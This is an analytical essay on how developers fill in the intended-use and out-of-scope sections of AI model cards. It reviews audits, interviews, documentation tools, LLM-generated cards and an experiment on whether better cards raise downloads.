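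In the same paper, the researchers wanted original writing from the cards of popular models. They started with 231 long English cards. Removing derivatives left 176, and keeping only one card from each organisation left 61. The drop from 176 to 61 reflects their judgement that cards from one developer tend to be alike. It is not an estimate of copying, because they did not measure the overlap. One of their examples is a pair of Google models, gemma-7b and gemma-7b-it, the second of which is a version tuned to follow instructions. The two could reasonably share a list of prohibited uses, but a description of direct use that fits one may not fit the other.

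Copying a model card becomes riskier when the new model does something different. If a developer fine-tunes an English-language model on Korean text and reuses the old card, which lists languages other than English as out of scope, the copied card excludes the use the new model was made for. It is more dangerous for a copied card to recommend a use that is no longer safe. For example, a base model's card may recommend it for general conversation, and that recommendation could remain on the card of a version whose fine-tuning has weakened its refusals of harmful requests. Copied statements about limitations may also be wrong, because the base model's developers tested different weights.

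Hugging Face lets authors list several base models for a merged model, and each may have its own statement of intended use. A developer who copies the statement from only one card leaves out the exclusions in the others. Copying all the statements could produce a card that both recommends and excludes the same use.

A link to the base model's card can be better than a copy of its text, because a copy won't include corrections the developers make later. Rao and colleagues counted cards that only refer to another card as lacking substance. That makes sense for a catalogue of risks, but a quantized model's intended-use section may need only such a reference, as long as the linked page stays online.

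A copied statement can be worse for readers than a blank one. "More information needed" at least makes it clear that the author has declared nothing. A statement written for another model looks like an answer, and a reader can discover the mistake only by finding the original card and comparing the two models. Researchers could check for this on a large scale by matching each duplicate with the base model named in its metadata and seeing whether the new model is a quantized version, a fine-tune or a merge. Rao and colleagues did not do this, so we can't tell from their data how many of the roughly 7,000 copied sections still described the model they were attached to.

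## How specific the statements are

Most developers who fill in an intended-use section name the model's task. Far fewer name a use to avoid, and those who do tend to choose a broad one, such as "critical decisions", without explaining the basis for the limit. The evidence on tasks and excluded uses is fairly good because several teams have read or sorted the text. There is much less evidence on reasons and test results, and none of the main audits has counted how often they appear in intended-use sections specifically.

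### What the sections contain

Liang and colleagues produced the largest breakdown, sorting the sentences in the filled-in Uses sections of their October 2022 snapshot into themes. Their software turned each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then grouped sentences with similar numbers. A section counted under a theme if at least one of its sentences belonged there.

| Theme | All cards | 100 most-downloaded models | Content of a sample sentence |
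|---|---|---|---|
| Designated function | 58.2% | 82.1% | The model can generate tweets about Indian politics |
| Operating instructions | 25.2% | 64.3% | Users should sample speech input at 16 kHz |
| Misapplications | 8.1% | 44.6% | The developers do not currently intend any production use |

In about 42% of the filled sections, the software recognised no sentence as describing what the model is for. The percentages for the three themes across all cards add up to 91.5%, so at least 8.5% of sections covered none of the themes, even if no section covered two.

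Sections for the most-downloaded models more often contained both a function and a misapplication. At least 15 of the estimated 56 sections had both, since 46 contained a function and 25 contained a misapplication. Among all cards, at most 8.1% had both, and the share could have been much lower. Part of this gap probably comes from length, since the top 100 cards averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards.

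The themes group sentences by topic, so sentences under the same theme can differ in how much a reader learns from them. The function theme includes both the model for tweets about Indian politics and one that its developers call "a general object detector". Some of the most useful sentences are operating instructions. For example, someone with telephone recordings, which are often sampled below 16 kHz, learns from the sample sentence that they need to convert the files first.

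### What a reader needs

An intended-use statement is usable if readers can compare their own plan with it and tell whether the plan fits. That takes five things:

- a task, narrow enough for readers to recognise whether theirs is the same one
- a user, which shows what skills and checks the developers were counting on
- operating conditions, such as the language, the quality of the input, or whether a person reviews the output
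- an excluded use, preferably one that a reasonable person might try
- evidence for the limit, such as a test result or a fact about the training data

The task, the user and the excluded use correspond to the three prompts in the 2019 proposal. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) recommends including scope and limitations in the task description, and warns against overstating how far the work generalises. It also recommends checking the declared use against the terms on which the developers obtained their data. Research-only access to the data is a reason to limit the model to research, however well it performs.

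Evidence for a limit lets readers apply the limit to uses the card doesn't list, as with the smile detector. It also helps them judge whether they could remove the limit themselves, for example by fine-tuning the model on better data.

Liang and colleagues published sample sentences that their software had picked at random from each group. Three of them show how much statements vary.

| | Italian text classifier | "General object detector" | Model "not designed for critical decisions" |
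|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Yes | Partly | No |
| User | No | No | No |
| Operating conditions | Partly | No | No |
| Excluded use | No | No | Partly |
| Evidence for the limit | No | No | No |

The developers of the first model intend it for "zero-shot text classification of Italian texts". "Zero-shot" means that users can supply their own categories without first training the model on examples of them. A company that wants to sort Italian customer emails by topic can see that this is the right kind of model. The statement specifies the language, though it rules out Spanish emails only by implication. It omits other operating conditions, such as how long the texts can be and whether slang causes problems.

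"General object detector" gives a rough idea of the task, finding objects in pictures. But many detectors recognise only a fixed list of categories, and a warehouse manager can't tell from the phrase whether that list includes forklifts. The word "general" also suggests that the model can handle any kind of picture, including X-rays and satellite images, which the developers may never have tried. Of the three statements, this one seems the most likely to mislead, because it implies broad use and gives no limits.

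In the third statement, the developers rule out critical decisions and any use with material consequences for a person's livelihood or wellbeing. This clearly covers a bank deciding on loans, but less clearly a charity sorting its mail, where a misfiled letter could delay someone's grant. Readers would rule out most commercial uses or hardly any, depending on how cautious they are. The developers also don't explain whether the model is too inaccurate for such decisions or whether they would object even if it were perfect.

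A broad prohibition can still be specific. The sentence in the misapplications group that rules out all production use, commercial or not, is broader than the one about critical decisions but easier to follow, because a company generally knows whether it is running a model in production.

These scores are for single sentences, and the rest of each card may fill some of the gaps. Reasons are most likely to appear in the Limitations section. About 30% of the filled-in Limitations sections mentioned weaknesses in the data. In one example, the developers warn that the training data comes mainly from biomedicine, so the model may do worse in other fields. Together with a statement of the task, that warning gives readers a limit and a reason for it. But few cards had a Limitations section, so only about 5% of all cards mentioned weaknesses in the data.

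A short statement can meet nearly all of these conditions. *What You Prompt is What You Get* (2026) adapts the model card to prompts, the instructions that developers give a language model when they build an application on it. Its example is an application that describes football players in words. The main use is educational, and the data covers men who played in the Premier League in 2017–18. Questions unrelated to the data are out of scope, and so is professional scouting. Scouting is excluded mainly because the application's capabilities are limited, and partly because the data is old. A scout can tell from this that the application is unsuitable for the job and that newer data alone would not fix it.

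### How often authors name an excluded use

People who read cards by hand have found excluded uses more often than Liang and colleagues' software did, but they mostly read the cards of popular or well-documented models. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023), Bhat, Coursey and colleagues scored 132 documents on 22 yes-or-no questions based on the 2019 proposal. Fifty were Hugging Face cards for models with more than 5,000 downloads a month, and the other 82 came from GitHub and companies.

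More than half of the 132 documents included intended uses, but only 32%, or about 42, included out-of-scope uses. More than half described one operating condition, the kind of input the model suits. Fewer than half gave examples of that input, and fewer than half explained how to use the model. The paper shows the scores for each source only in a bar chart, but Hugging Face cards did worse than the other documents on all of these questions, so fewer than 32% of them included out-of-scope uses. Hugging Face cards for the most popular models were no more complete than the rest of the Hugging Face sample.

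Bhat and colleagues also scored a group of GitHub documents that never mentioned model cards. These did about as well as the model cards from companies and GitHub, or better, on intended uses and instructions. Programmers seem to usually explain what their software is for, with or without a model card. But developers who had chosen to adopt the model card format included out-of-scope uses more systematically.

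The rubric has two limits as a measure of specificity. It records whether the information is there, not whether it is complete or correct, so "general object detector" would probably get a yes for intended use. Bhat and colleagues also mostly left out linked papers, because papers address academic readers, who may have little in common with the people choosing a model. But 44% of the Hugging Face cards simply identified the model as an implementation of a paper and linked to it, and some of those papers may describe the model's uses well.

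Gao, Zahedi and colleagues looked at what the exclusions contain in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024). They started with 2,347 documents, including 1,869 cards from Hugging Face's 2,000 most-downloaded models in December 2023. They kept those with ethics-related content and selected one from each group of near-identical texts, which left 265 documents, 186 of them from Hugging Face.

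Of these 186 cards, 53 (28%) described an out-of-scope use, which Gao and colleagues define as one that the model's design doesn't suit or for which the stakes are too high. Thirty-seven cards (20%) mentioned malicious use, a separate category in which people know the risks and deliberately cause harm. Both rates look low, given that every card in the selection discusses ethics in some way. They are shares of distinct texts, so they don't show how many cards on the Hub contain such a statement.

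About 53% of the out-of-scope statements concerned critical tasks, so the broad prohibition scored above belongs to the most common type. Some developers are more precise. The card for a model that predicts personality from text rules out critical decisions about individuals and gives employment, education and legal matters as examples, so an employer who wants to screen applicants can easily see that it applies. Gao and colleagues also put statements about factual accuracy in the critical-task group. According to one such statement, which several cards share, using the model to represent people or events truthfully is out of scope because the developers did not train it to do that.

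Another 31% of the statements concerned how people deploy the model. The card for Falcon-180B, a large language model from the Technology Innovation Institute, lists "Production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation" as out of scope. This does not exclude any particular use, and a hospital or a games studio would learn that it needs to do an assessment but not what to look for. The card for Meta's translation model NLLB-200 leaves little to interpret, since it describes the model as "not released for production deployment".

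Statements about malicious use were usually short lists. About 63% concerned harmful or offensive content, 18% disinformation and propaganda, and 11% violations of privacy. These lists show what the developers object to, but they are less helpful to a well-meaning person choosing a model, who wants to know which legitimate uses are likely to go wrong.

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) found a similar imbalance in a very small sample of ten Hugging Face cards. The researchers checked the cards against 43 documentation requirements they had drawn up, mainly from 26 AI ethics guidelines and three documentation frameworks. Five of the cards were drawn at random from 22 that earlier studies, including those by Bhat's and Gao's teams, had singled out as good. The other five came from the 30 models trending in January and February 2025.

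Almost all of the ten cards described intended uses, but fewer covered limitations or inappropriate uses. None explained how a person could override the model's output, which matters when a model helps make decisions. Half the cards were included as good examples, so ordinary cards are probably worse.

The ethics guidelines may not give card authors much help with exclusions. Puhlfürß and colleagues report that the guidelines often call for safety measures and explanations of the model's output but rarely discuss permitted and restricted uses. Only one guideline mentioned that people might use a civilian model for military purposes.

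### Warnings without a test

A warning is easier to act on if the developers report what they tested and what went wrong. Gao and colleagues looked for this kind of detail in statements about risky model behaviour, such as biased or offensive output. Of the documents that discussed these risks, about 75% mentioned them only briefly, about 19% gave examples, and about 6% reported measured results.

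One of the better cards, for a classifier of toxic comments, includes a table of the classifier's performance for different ethnic groups, genders and disabilities. A moderator could use the table to decide which comments need a second look. Many authors warn only that the output may be biased, without saying against whom. These generic warnings made up about 38% of all remarks on bias.

Advice to users was somewhat more concrete. Of the 75 documents that suggested ways to reduce a risk, 26 gave directions a developer could follow, such as screening the model's inputs and outputs. The most common suggestion was to assess the risks of one's own application, usually without guidance on how. Gao and colleagues did not grade the statements about excluded uses in the same way, so the 6% figure can't be applied to them directly. Exclusions probably don't have much better support than risks, since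 many of them consist of a phrase about critical tasks.

Chae and colleagues make the same criticism of the popular models they studied in January 2026. They found that safety sections often rely on broad disclaimers, such as "may generate harmful content". The developers don't specify how they evaluated the model, what failures they saw or what kind of pressure made its safeguards fail. A general disclaimer wouldn't help anyone prepare for a model that refuses a harmful request when a user makes it directly but complies when the user presents it as part of a story.

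Chae and colleagues do not report how many cards have this problem, so "often" is their judgement, not a measurement. Their word list is another reason to expect that many of the 376 models with "safety-specific fields" have little safety information. The words for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers include any form of "capability", and those for information security include "availability". A developer who praised a model's coding capabilities would therefore have produced a match without mentioning any danger.

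Mamirov and colleagues scored 100 cards on a three-level scale and found that card authors often mentioned limitations, bias and safety evaluation but rarely described them in depth. Technical topics such as model architecture got the most consistent detail. The researchers don't give the split for out-of-scope use in their text, so it is unclear how many of the roughly 60 cards that addressed it went beyond a superficial remark.

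### Models without a single purpose

Developers of general-purpose models could object that the first item on the list, a named task, makes no sense for them. People use the same language model to translate letters, write code and summarise contracts, and developers can't foresee every use. A partial list of tasks might wrongly suggest that the model is unsuited to everything else, while "text generation" would be accurate but too broad to be useful.

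This is a fair objection to demanding a full list of uses, and the 2019 proposal already accepted broad answers from developers who had built a model for a broad purpose. But it doesn't excuse vague statements about the many models with a specific job, such as the Italian classifier or the personality predictor. Developers of more general models have still written something about use. Puhlfürß and colleagues read ten cards, including those for Falcon-180B, OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper and the image generator FLUX.1. The inappropriate uses they found included autonomous decision-making for Whisper and fact-checking for FLUX.1.

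European policymakers also assume that developers can describe the intended use of a general-purpose model. According to Chae and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for such models includes a documentation form that covers intended use and restrictions. Developers can follow the code to meet duties that took effect in August 2025 under the EU's AI Act. Models with a free and open-source licence are generally exempt from the documentation duties, unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

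Developers who can't list every use can still state what they exclude and what they have tested. The template that Chae and colleagues propose for general-purpose open-weight models has spaces for intended uses and for discouraged or out-of-scope uses. Developers also tick the assumptions they made about deployment, for example that others will fine-tune the model or that nobody will monitor its use.

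Most of the template covers testing. Developers describe how the model responds to a direct harmful request, a paraphrased one, a fictional framing and a conversation that escalates. A sample entry is "Refuses 95% of direct requests, provides alternative". They also record the size of the test set, who or what judged the answers, and whether they tested the model on medical, legal, financial and crisis-related questions. Near the end, they list known failures and anything they did not test well enough, such as safety in other languages or the model's behaviour when it can use tools.

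A company that wants to build a Portuguese-language health chatbot could learn from a completed template that the developers tested medical questions but did not systematically check whether the model stays safe across languages. The developers could provide this information just by keeping a record of their own work, even if they hadn't foreseen the chatbot.

The reply is only partly convincing, because a list of exclusions is bound to be incomplete too. If developers write it from memory, it will probably contain the obvious abuses that already dominate existing cards. Reporting tests instead avoids that problem, but it doesn't tell readers whether the model is suitable for uses the developers haven't tested. Most uses of a general-purpose model will be untested, so users still have to do much of the testing themselves.

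The template also focuses on safety and leaves out performance benchmarks unrelated to it. A law firm could learn from it whether the model avoids giving specific legal advice without a disclaimer, but not whether the model summarises contracts accurately. To show that, the developers would have to report ordinary performance tests in similar detail, including the kinds of document they used and the errors they found.

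The template is several pages of checkboxes and blanks, whereas the model cards proposed in 2019 were meant to be one or two pages long. Chae and colleagues warn against overloading model cards, and they leave open whether fuller documentation would reduce misuse. A developer with little time could write a three-sentence version that gives the tasks and languages they tested, the worst failure they saw, and one plausible use they would advise against.

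## Why developers leave the section blank or vague, and what tools change

Developers who write little about intended use say they can't foresee what people will do with a general-purpose model, or that they see little to gain from listing its weaknesses. Some doubt that filling in the section is their job. Researchers have built tools that add text to model cards, but they haven't yet shown that any of these tools gets developers to say more about what they intend.

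The fullest account of the reasons comes from *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 17 people who had documented generative models on Hugging Face or GitHub. Fourteen of them fine-tuned existing models, two built foundation models and one distilled large models into smaller ones. Nine also let the researchers analyse their documentation. The paper groups the problems into uncertainty about what to document, how to evaluate it, and who should do so.

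The study doesn't report how many of the 17 participants held each view, so we can learn from the interviews which reasons exist but not how common they are. All the participants lived in the US or the EU. They had volunteered for a study about documentation, so they probably care more about it than most developers do.

### What to write and what to leave out

Some of the developers questioned whether open-source projects need this kind of documentation. One, who makes models for creative writing, said his users skip the card and ask him on Discord what the model does. Two others had worked hard on sections about bias and limitations but got almost no response from users.

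When developers did document a model's behaviour, they tended to choose whatever was easy to measure. One tested his model on FairFace, a benchmark for gender, race and age bias, because it was simple to run and other people had used it. He did not test for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), because he rarely saw companies do so. Another would document whichever property was "the easiest and most quantifiable". This preference discourages developers from filling in the intended-use section, since no benchmark produces a list of users or unsuitable uses.

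Developers also have commercial reasons for leaving out weaknesses. One asked "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses" when they could praise the model's potential. Another, at a start-up that sells efficient models, thought bias and hallucination could technically be measured but said the company was putting efficiency first. Some participants also withheld details of their training data because part of it was copyrighted or because competitors could use it. Withholding these details can remove the evidence for a model's limits, since that evidence is often in the data.

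The two developers who held back weaknesses seem to have known what they were leaving out, so Tang and colleagues may be too generous in treating these cases as uncertainty about how much to disclose. This matters for choosing a remedy, because a better template can help developers who don't know what to write but does little for those who expect to lose customers by disclosing weaknesses.

### Uses that developers can't foresee

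One participant had previously worked on a model that detects empathy in text, and said its use could be determined properly. With a large language model, he said, "You can't specifically say it should be used for this purpose." He found misuse even harder to predict and called his attempts "a speculative guess". He tried the model out with colleagues, then asked his company's legal consultants, who knew of misuses he hadn't thought of, but a hobbyist usually has no legal consultants to ask.

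Another participant's group wrote its whole card itself except the part on bias, risks and limitations, which an ethics team helped with. A developer in an academic group without such a team said that people who build models aren't necessarily trained to assess these problems and "don't really know where to start".

In Hugging Face's *User Studies*, part of its 2022 guidebook, eight respondents ranked the sections of a model card by how easy they were to write, and agreed that uses, limitations and risks were the hardest. The survey was very small, and only two respondents were machine-learning engineers. The others included a lawyer, an executive assistant and a research intern. Still, the result matches what Tang and colleagues heard from people who publish models.

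The creative-writing developer could say exactly what his model was for, but he had little evidence of how well it suited that use because he found no good benchmark for storytelling. He compared outputs from the same prompt by eye, and he left standard test results off the card because he saw no need for a maths test on a story-writing model.

Not every card was vague. One that Tang and colleagues examined rules out using the model for critical automatic decisions or for assessing people for employment, education or credit, and lists misuses such as spam and surveillance without consent. Its wording overlaps with that of the SmolVLM card, so the developers may have started from a shared text.

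### Whose job it is

The third uncertainty arises because several parties handle a model and each sees only part of its history. A fine-tuner may not know what went into the base model, and the fine-tuner and the base model's developer may both be unaware of who deploys the result.

Some developers expect others to examine bias in the datasets and base models they build on. One thought his model might treat genders differently, but saw no need to report it because the datasets and base models were public. He supposed that "there might be people who are doing it". If everyone who builds on a public dataset assumes this, nobody tests the finished model. A test of the base model would not establish whether a fine-tuned version is biased.

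The developers whom Tang and colleagues quote pass responsibility for intended use to whoever deploys the model. One of them, at a start-up, tests models for paying customers extensively on the uses those customers care about. For open models he relies on standard benchmarks, and the documentation tells users to "re-check" quality in their own application.

That advice is sensible, since the person who deploys a model knows the setting best. But a user who has to test everything gets little help deciding which models are worth testing. The contrast also suggests that the developer can document performance for particular uses, and does so when a customer names the use and pays for the work.

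Other participants worried about liability. The creative-writing developer asked whether a model's creator or its user is liable when someone misuses generated content. He would prefer a broad licence like MIT, under which the owner takes no responsibility for what others do. Another developer's team pasted the same disclaimer into every card so people would know the team was not liable: "we just provide the files."

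Tang and colleagues don't examine whether describing appropriate use really increases a developer's legal liability. A clear warning might even help the developer, by making it harder for a user to claim ignorance. A disclaimer pasted into every card gives much weaker guidance, because it shows that the developers reject responsibility but can't help readers tell one model from another.

The creative-writing developer also argued that documentation "doesn't prevent any risk", because he can't control who abuses the model. This is mostly right about people who intend harm. It is less convincing about people who choose an unsuitable model by mistake, such as the shop that wants to use a smile detector to measure customer satisfaction, because they have good reason to follow a warning if they see one.

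Tang and colleagues suggest that platforms define separate roles. A base model's developer would document the training data, a fine-tuner would report tests in the field the model was tuned for, and a deployer would keep the list of intended and unintended uses up to date. Platforms could also notify developers who built on a base model when someone changes its documentation.

Deployers are well placed to record how people actually use a model. But the proposal makes them responsible for stating its intended uses, which they need to know before they choose a model. For example, a clinic comparing two mental-health chatbots needs to know whether the developers built them for patients or for research. If the developers wait for a deployer to fill in the uses, the first clinic to consider either chatbot won't have that information.

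### Prompts for people who write cards

After its survey, Hugging Face added default text to the bias, risks and limitations section of its card-writing tool, based on wording that recurs in the cards of popular models of the same type. Hugging Face says the prompts led people to create more cards, but gives no figures. It does not describe any default text for the uses section, which respondents also found hard.

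Default text on uses might not have improved the section. An author who accepts a general paragraph about language models fills the section without describing the specific model, as does the developer who uses the standard disclaimer.

Bhat and colleagues built a tool, DocML, that prompts developers to write the text themselves instead of supplying it. It works inside JupyterLab, a program data scientists use to write and run code in notebooks. A panel beside the notebook lists the sections from the 2019 model card proposal. Users can hover over a heading to see what belongs there, or follow a link to a good example. When they export the card, the tool lists any sections still empty.

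The researchers tested DocML with 16 people who had all shared at least one model before. After everyone was introduced to the model card proposal, eight used the tool and eight used an ordinary notebook. Each participant received a notebook with an incomplete card and had about 20 minutes for each of two tasks. In one task, they chose between two models and completed the card for the one they chose. In the other, they built a new model and updated the documentation.

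Without DocML, only one of the eight people changed the Intended Use section. Five edited the section on hyperparameters (the settings that control training), and most of the new text was about the model's evaluation. With DocML, three people wrote about ethics, which nobody in the other group did. Two added a problem statement explaining the context in which they were developing the model.

A problem statement is close to an intended use, but Bhat and colleagues do not report that anyone using DocML edited the Intended Use section. The study therefore gives no direct evidence that the prompts improve that section. The test card may partly explain the lack of reported edits, because it already had an intended-use section, which the check for empty sections would not have flagged.

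The effect on ethics text is also less certain than it looks. Even if the tool had no effect on whether these three people wrote about ethics, there was a one-in-ten chance that all three would be in the DocML group. A technical fault also kept one of them from using DocML until the end of the second task. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory study can't properly measure the effect of reminders when everyone has just heard about model cards. It remains unknown whether the reminders work months later, when a developer is busy and no researcher is watching.

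Google's Model Card Toolkit, released in 2020, can put test statistics on a card automatically, but when they searched GitHub, they found only one repository with a model card made with it. They suspect that the toolkit offers too little help with sections where a person has to explain intentions and concerns.

### Example uses that the developer didn't choose

RiskRAG, the tool that drafts risk reports, supplies the uses itself. Rao and colleagues designed it with 16 developers, who reviewed successive versions of a risk report. The developers found "text generation" too general and wanted concrete examples of real applications, such as summarising news for journalists, that would help them picture what could go wrong.

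RiskRAG bases the risks in its reports on text that people wrote. It searches 2,672 distinct model card texts and 649 reported AI incidents for material about similar models, and a language model adapts what it finds. The example uses come from ExploreGen, another language-model tool, which generates possible uses in 46 fields and ranks them by likelihood. The report includes the top four. Each use specifies a purpose, a deployer and the people the system would affect. These uses are far more specific than most developers' statements, but the model's developer has not chosen any of them.

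In the first user study, 50 developers each wrote two emails asking a manager to approve a model for a recruitment chatbot. For one email they had the risk-related sections of the model's original card, and for the other a RiskRAG report. About 74% preferred RiskRAG. On a five-point scale, the developers gave it 4.46 for covering a wide range of risks, compared with 3.40 for the original cards. The scores for relevance to the chatbot, 4.27 and 4.04, were not significantly different statistically.

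The second study involved 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. They chose between two models for describing photographs or subtitling speech, then read a risk report and could change their choice. Researchers who scored the answers found that developers and designers justified their choices better after reading RiskRAG reports than after reading the original cards. Media professionals also did somewhat better, but the difference was not significant. Between 58% and 70% of each group preferred RiskRAG.

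Developers and media professionals also became less confident in their choices after reading either kind of report. The drop was larger with RiskRAG, but the difference between the two kinds of report was not significant. Rao and colleagues attribute the larger drop to more careful thinking, and participants' comments partly support this.

These results are good evidence that the reports help readers, but they don't isolate the effect of the example uses, because RiskRAG also changed the layout, ranked the risks and added ways to reduce them. The studies also didn't cover whether the models' developers had the example uses in mind or would object to them. On a published card, readers could easily mistake a likely use for one that the developers recommend.

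### Cards written by a language model

A language model can also write the whole card. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* tested this in two stages on 48 popular models with long cards.

They first had Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking move the text of the existing cards into a standard template, with instructions to add nothing and to write "Not available" where a card had no relevant text. The model invented or misread content on one card for out-of-scope uses, on four for intended uses, and on 15 out of 48 for intended users, which tied for the most of any section. In almost all of those 15, it expanded the audience, for example to "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators", when the original card named only some of these groups or none.

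The researchers corrected these errors and used the results as a standard for the second stage. They removed the original cards from the repositories and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro most of the other readable files. These included configuration files, which record how a model is built, tokenizer files, which define how it splits text into pieces, and the research paper for the 26 of 48 models that had one. Gemini had to base every statement on these files, cite its source, and write "Insufficient information" if the files didn't contain the answer. The researchers then repeated the test without the papers.

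| Section | Left blank in the original cards | Left blank when generated from all files | Left blank when generated without the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 26 |
| Intended users | 14 of 48 | 13 of 48 | 20 of 26 |
| Out-of-scope uses | 19 of 48 | 16 of 48 | 19 of 26 |

When given all the files, the generator left these sections blank about as often as the human authors had. Without the paper, it could name neither users nor out-of-scope uses for most models. The last column covers only the 26 models with papers, so it is not directly comparable with the other columns. But even if all 13 user sections that the generator left blank with all the files belonged to those 26 models, removing the papers added at least seven more. By the same reasoning, it added at least three blank sections for out-of-scope uses.

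The researchers also scored how similar in meaning the cards generated with and without the paper were, where 1 is practically the same. The average was 0.88 for intended uses, 0.84 for out-of-scope uses and 0.79 for intended users. When they removed the configuration files instead, all three averages were at least 0.92.

Even without the paper, the generator always wrote something about intended uses, probably because it can infer a purpose from the type of model. When the researchers kept the papers but removed the configuration files, it left intended uses blank for four of 46 models. Four cases are not many, but they fit the idea that the generator was partly describing what that type of model does.

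The study's overall scores don't establish whether the inferred purposes were right. The generated cards had an average similarity of 0.9 to the originals, but two texts about the same model can score highly even if one recommends a use that the other excludes. A panel of language models also judged 26 of the 48 cards to be free of factual errors. One of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had written the cards. The panel checked statements only against the repository files, so a purpose that seemed plausible from the files could pass even if the developers had not intended it.

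Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *MetaGAI* on 2,541 models and datasets, each with a paper, a GitHub repository and a Hugging Face page. Language models combined all three sources into a reference card for each. Ten language models then wrote cards from the papers alone. On average, these cards included over 70% of the reference content on explicit topics such as model details, but less than half on abstract ones such as ethical considerations.

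The best model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, omitted about 21% of the fields in the reference model cards, and did little better when the researchers gave it all three sources. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it struggled to combine information scattered through long texts. Newer models will probably be better at this and miss fewer of the facts that developers have recorded.

This doesn't show that a better model could recover an intention nobody recorded. The reference cards come from the same documents, so they would omit it too. The benchmark therefore wouldn't penalize a generator for leaving the intention out, and it can't measure whether a guess was correct.

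### Capability and intention

A repository's files may show which inputs a model accepts and what task its developers trained it for, and anyone can run the model to learn more about what it can do. The repository contains less evidence of what the developers wanted people to use it for.

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model to summarise medical notes. The team intends it for research, because nobody has checked how often its summaries omit an allergy, but never writes this down. A tool that generates model cards would find medical notes and a summarisation task, and could plausibly list doctors as the intended users. The card would describe the model's capability correctly but misstate its intended use, which could harm patients.

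A generator may be able to infer developers' intentions from their paper, choice of data or licence. In the experiment with the papers, the generator with all the files left slightly fewer out-of-scope sections blank than the original authors had. This suggests that some developers had written down limits elsewhere and never copied them to the card, an omission a generator can easily fix. But 22 of these 48 popular models had no paper, and the share without one is probably higher among the hobby projects and small fine-tunes that make up much of the Hub.

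The developers may also have had no particular use in mind. The participant who couldn't name a purpose for a language model may have been answering accurately. In that case, a generator can still describe what the model can do. It should also say that the developers named no particular users, because listing researchers, businesses and educators would report a decision that nobody made.

For limits that anyone can test, such as the languages a model handles, a generator with access to test results could do better than a developer writing from memory. Readers might not care what the developers intended in these cases, as long as they can find out whether the model works for them. Intentions matter more for limits that depend on what only the developers know. A generator can learn from files which tests they ran, but seldom which ones they skipped because they never expected anyone to use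 the model that way.

Other limits, like the research-only restriction on COLIPRI's card, are the developers' decision. This is a practical problem because some developers in Tang and colleagues' interviews avoid precise descriptions of appropriate use so that nobody can hold them to one. If software writes the description, readers will see a commitment under the developer's name that the developer may never have read.

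Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for people to check. That would catch many errors, but the person checking would often be the same developer who didn't have time to write the section or didn't want to. Approving a fluent paragraph takes less effort than correcting it, so errors could still get through. This risk already exists, because the add-on in Hugging Face's release checklist lets a coding agent prepare the card.

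A safer tool would fill in what the files support, with a source for each statement, and then ask the developer whom they built the model for, which uses they tested and which they would advise against. If the developer didn't answer, the tool would note that in the card. Gemini's instructions to cite sources and flag missing information already cover the first step. Answering the questions would take the developer a few minutes, and none of these studies tested whether developers who now leave the section blank would do it.

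## Whether people choosing a model read and reward the section

A stated limit on a model's use can guide only the people who read it, and hardly anyone has measured how many do. Popular models tend to have fuller cards, and one experiment found mixed evidence that adding a card increases downloads. But on models' discussion pages, users ask more about getting a model to run than about what it is for. No published experiment seems to have tested whether changing an intended-use statement affects which model readers choose.

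### An experiment with 42 new cards

In November 2022, Liang and colleagues tested whether better cards attract users. They picked 42 models from 2021 or 2022 that were among the 5,000 most downloaded and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each, spending about 40 minutes per card. The new cards averaged 596.5 words, about three times the average on the Hub. For controls, the researchers randomly drew 92 models that met the same criteria. They uploaded the new cards in two batches, a week apart, and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after.

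Downloads can rise or fall across the whole site, so a before-and-after comparison could mislead. Liang and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts the change among the controls from the change among the models with new cards. They first divided each model's weekly downloads by its average before the upload, so that every model started at 1 and very popular models counted no more than the rest.

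Their formula has four terms: the controls' starting level, any initial gap between the two groups, the change among the controls, and the extra change among the models with new cards, which is the estimated effect. If the controls grew by 5% and the other models by 12%, the estimate would be seven percentage points. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same percentage if nobody had added cards.

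| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Week of upload | 7 November 2022 | 14 November 2022 |
| Models with new cards | 26 | 16 |
| Change in their downloads (95% confidence interval) | +2.2% (−1.5% to 5.9%) | +29.0% (10.6% to 47.5%) |
| Change among controls | +2.4% (0.5% to 4.4%) | No significant change |

Downloads of the models with new cards grew significantly more than those of the controls in the second batch (p = 0.01), but slightly less in the first.

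Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, because fewer people were looking for models. This isn't very convincing. Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and the controls went through the same holiday. The researchers also mention the small sample, but the first batch was larger than the second and gave a more precise result. Its whole confidence interval is well below the second batch's, so chance alone doesn't easily explain the difference between the batches.

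Downloads grew by about 12% on average across all 42 models, but by only about 3% when the more precise batch is given more weight. The journal version of the paper, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, no longer mentions the experiment in its abstract and reports the results in the extended data. The researchers still call the effect "moderate", which seems generous given the first batch.

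Even a reliable rise in downloads would not show that anyone followed the intended-use text. The researchers added whole cards, so a code example or the training details may have attracted the new users. The new cards may also have made the models easier to find, if their headers supplied fields that the Hub's search filters use. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people read a card, because they include automated requests from scripts and applications.

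Another problem with judging this section by downloads is that a good out-of-scope statement should persuade some people not to use the model. If a card warned clearly that a speech recogniser fails on telephone recordings, call centres would choose another model and downloads might fall, even though the section had worked as intended.

### Why two studies disagree about popularity

Liang and colleagues found that the most-downloaded models had longer and fuller cards. Chae and colleagues found no similar pattern among the 500 most-downloaded models of January 2026. They plotted each model's total downloads against the number of governance-related keywords in its documentation and fitted several kinds of curve. Downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts in every fit (R² < 0.01).

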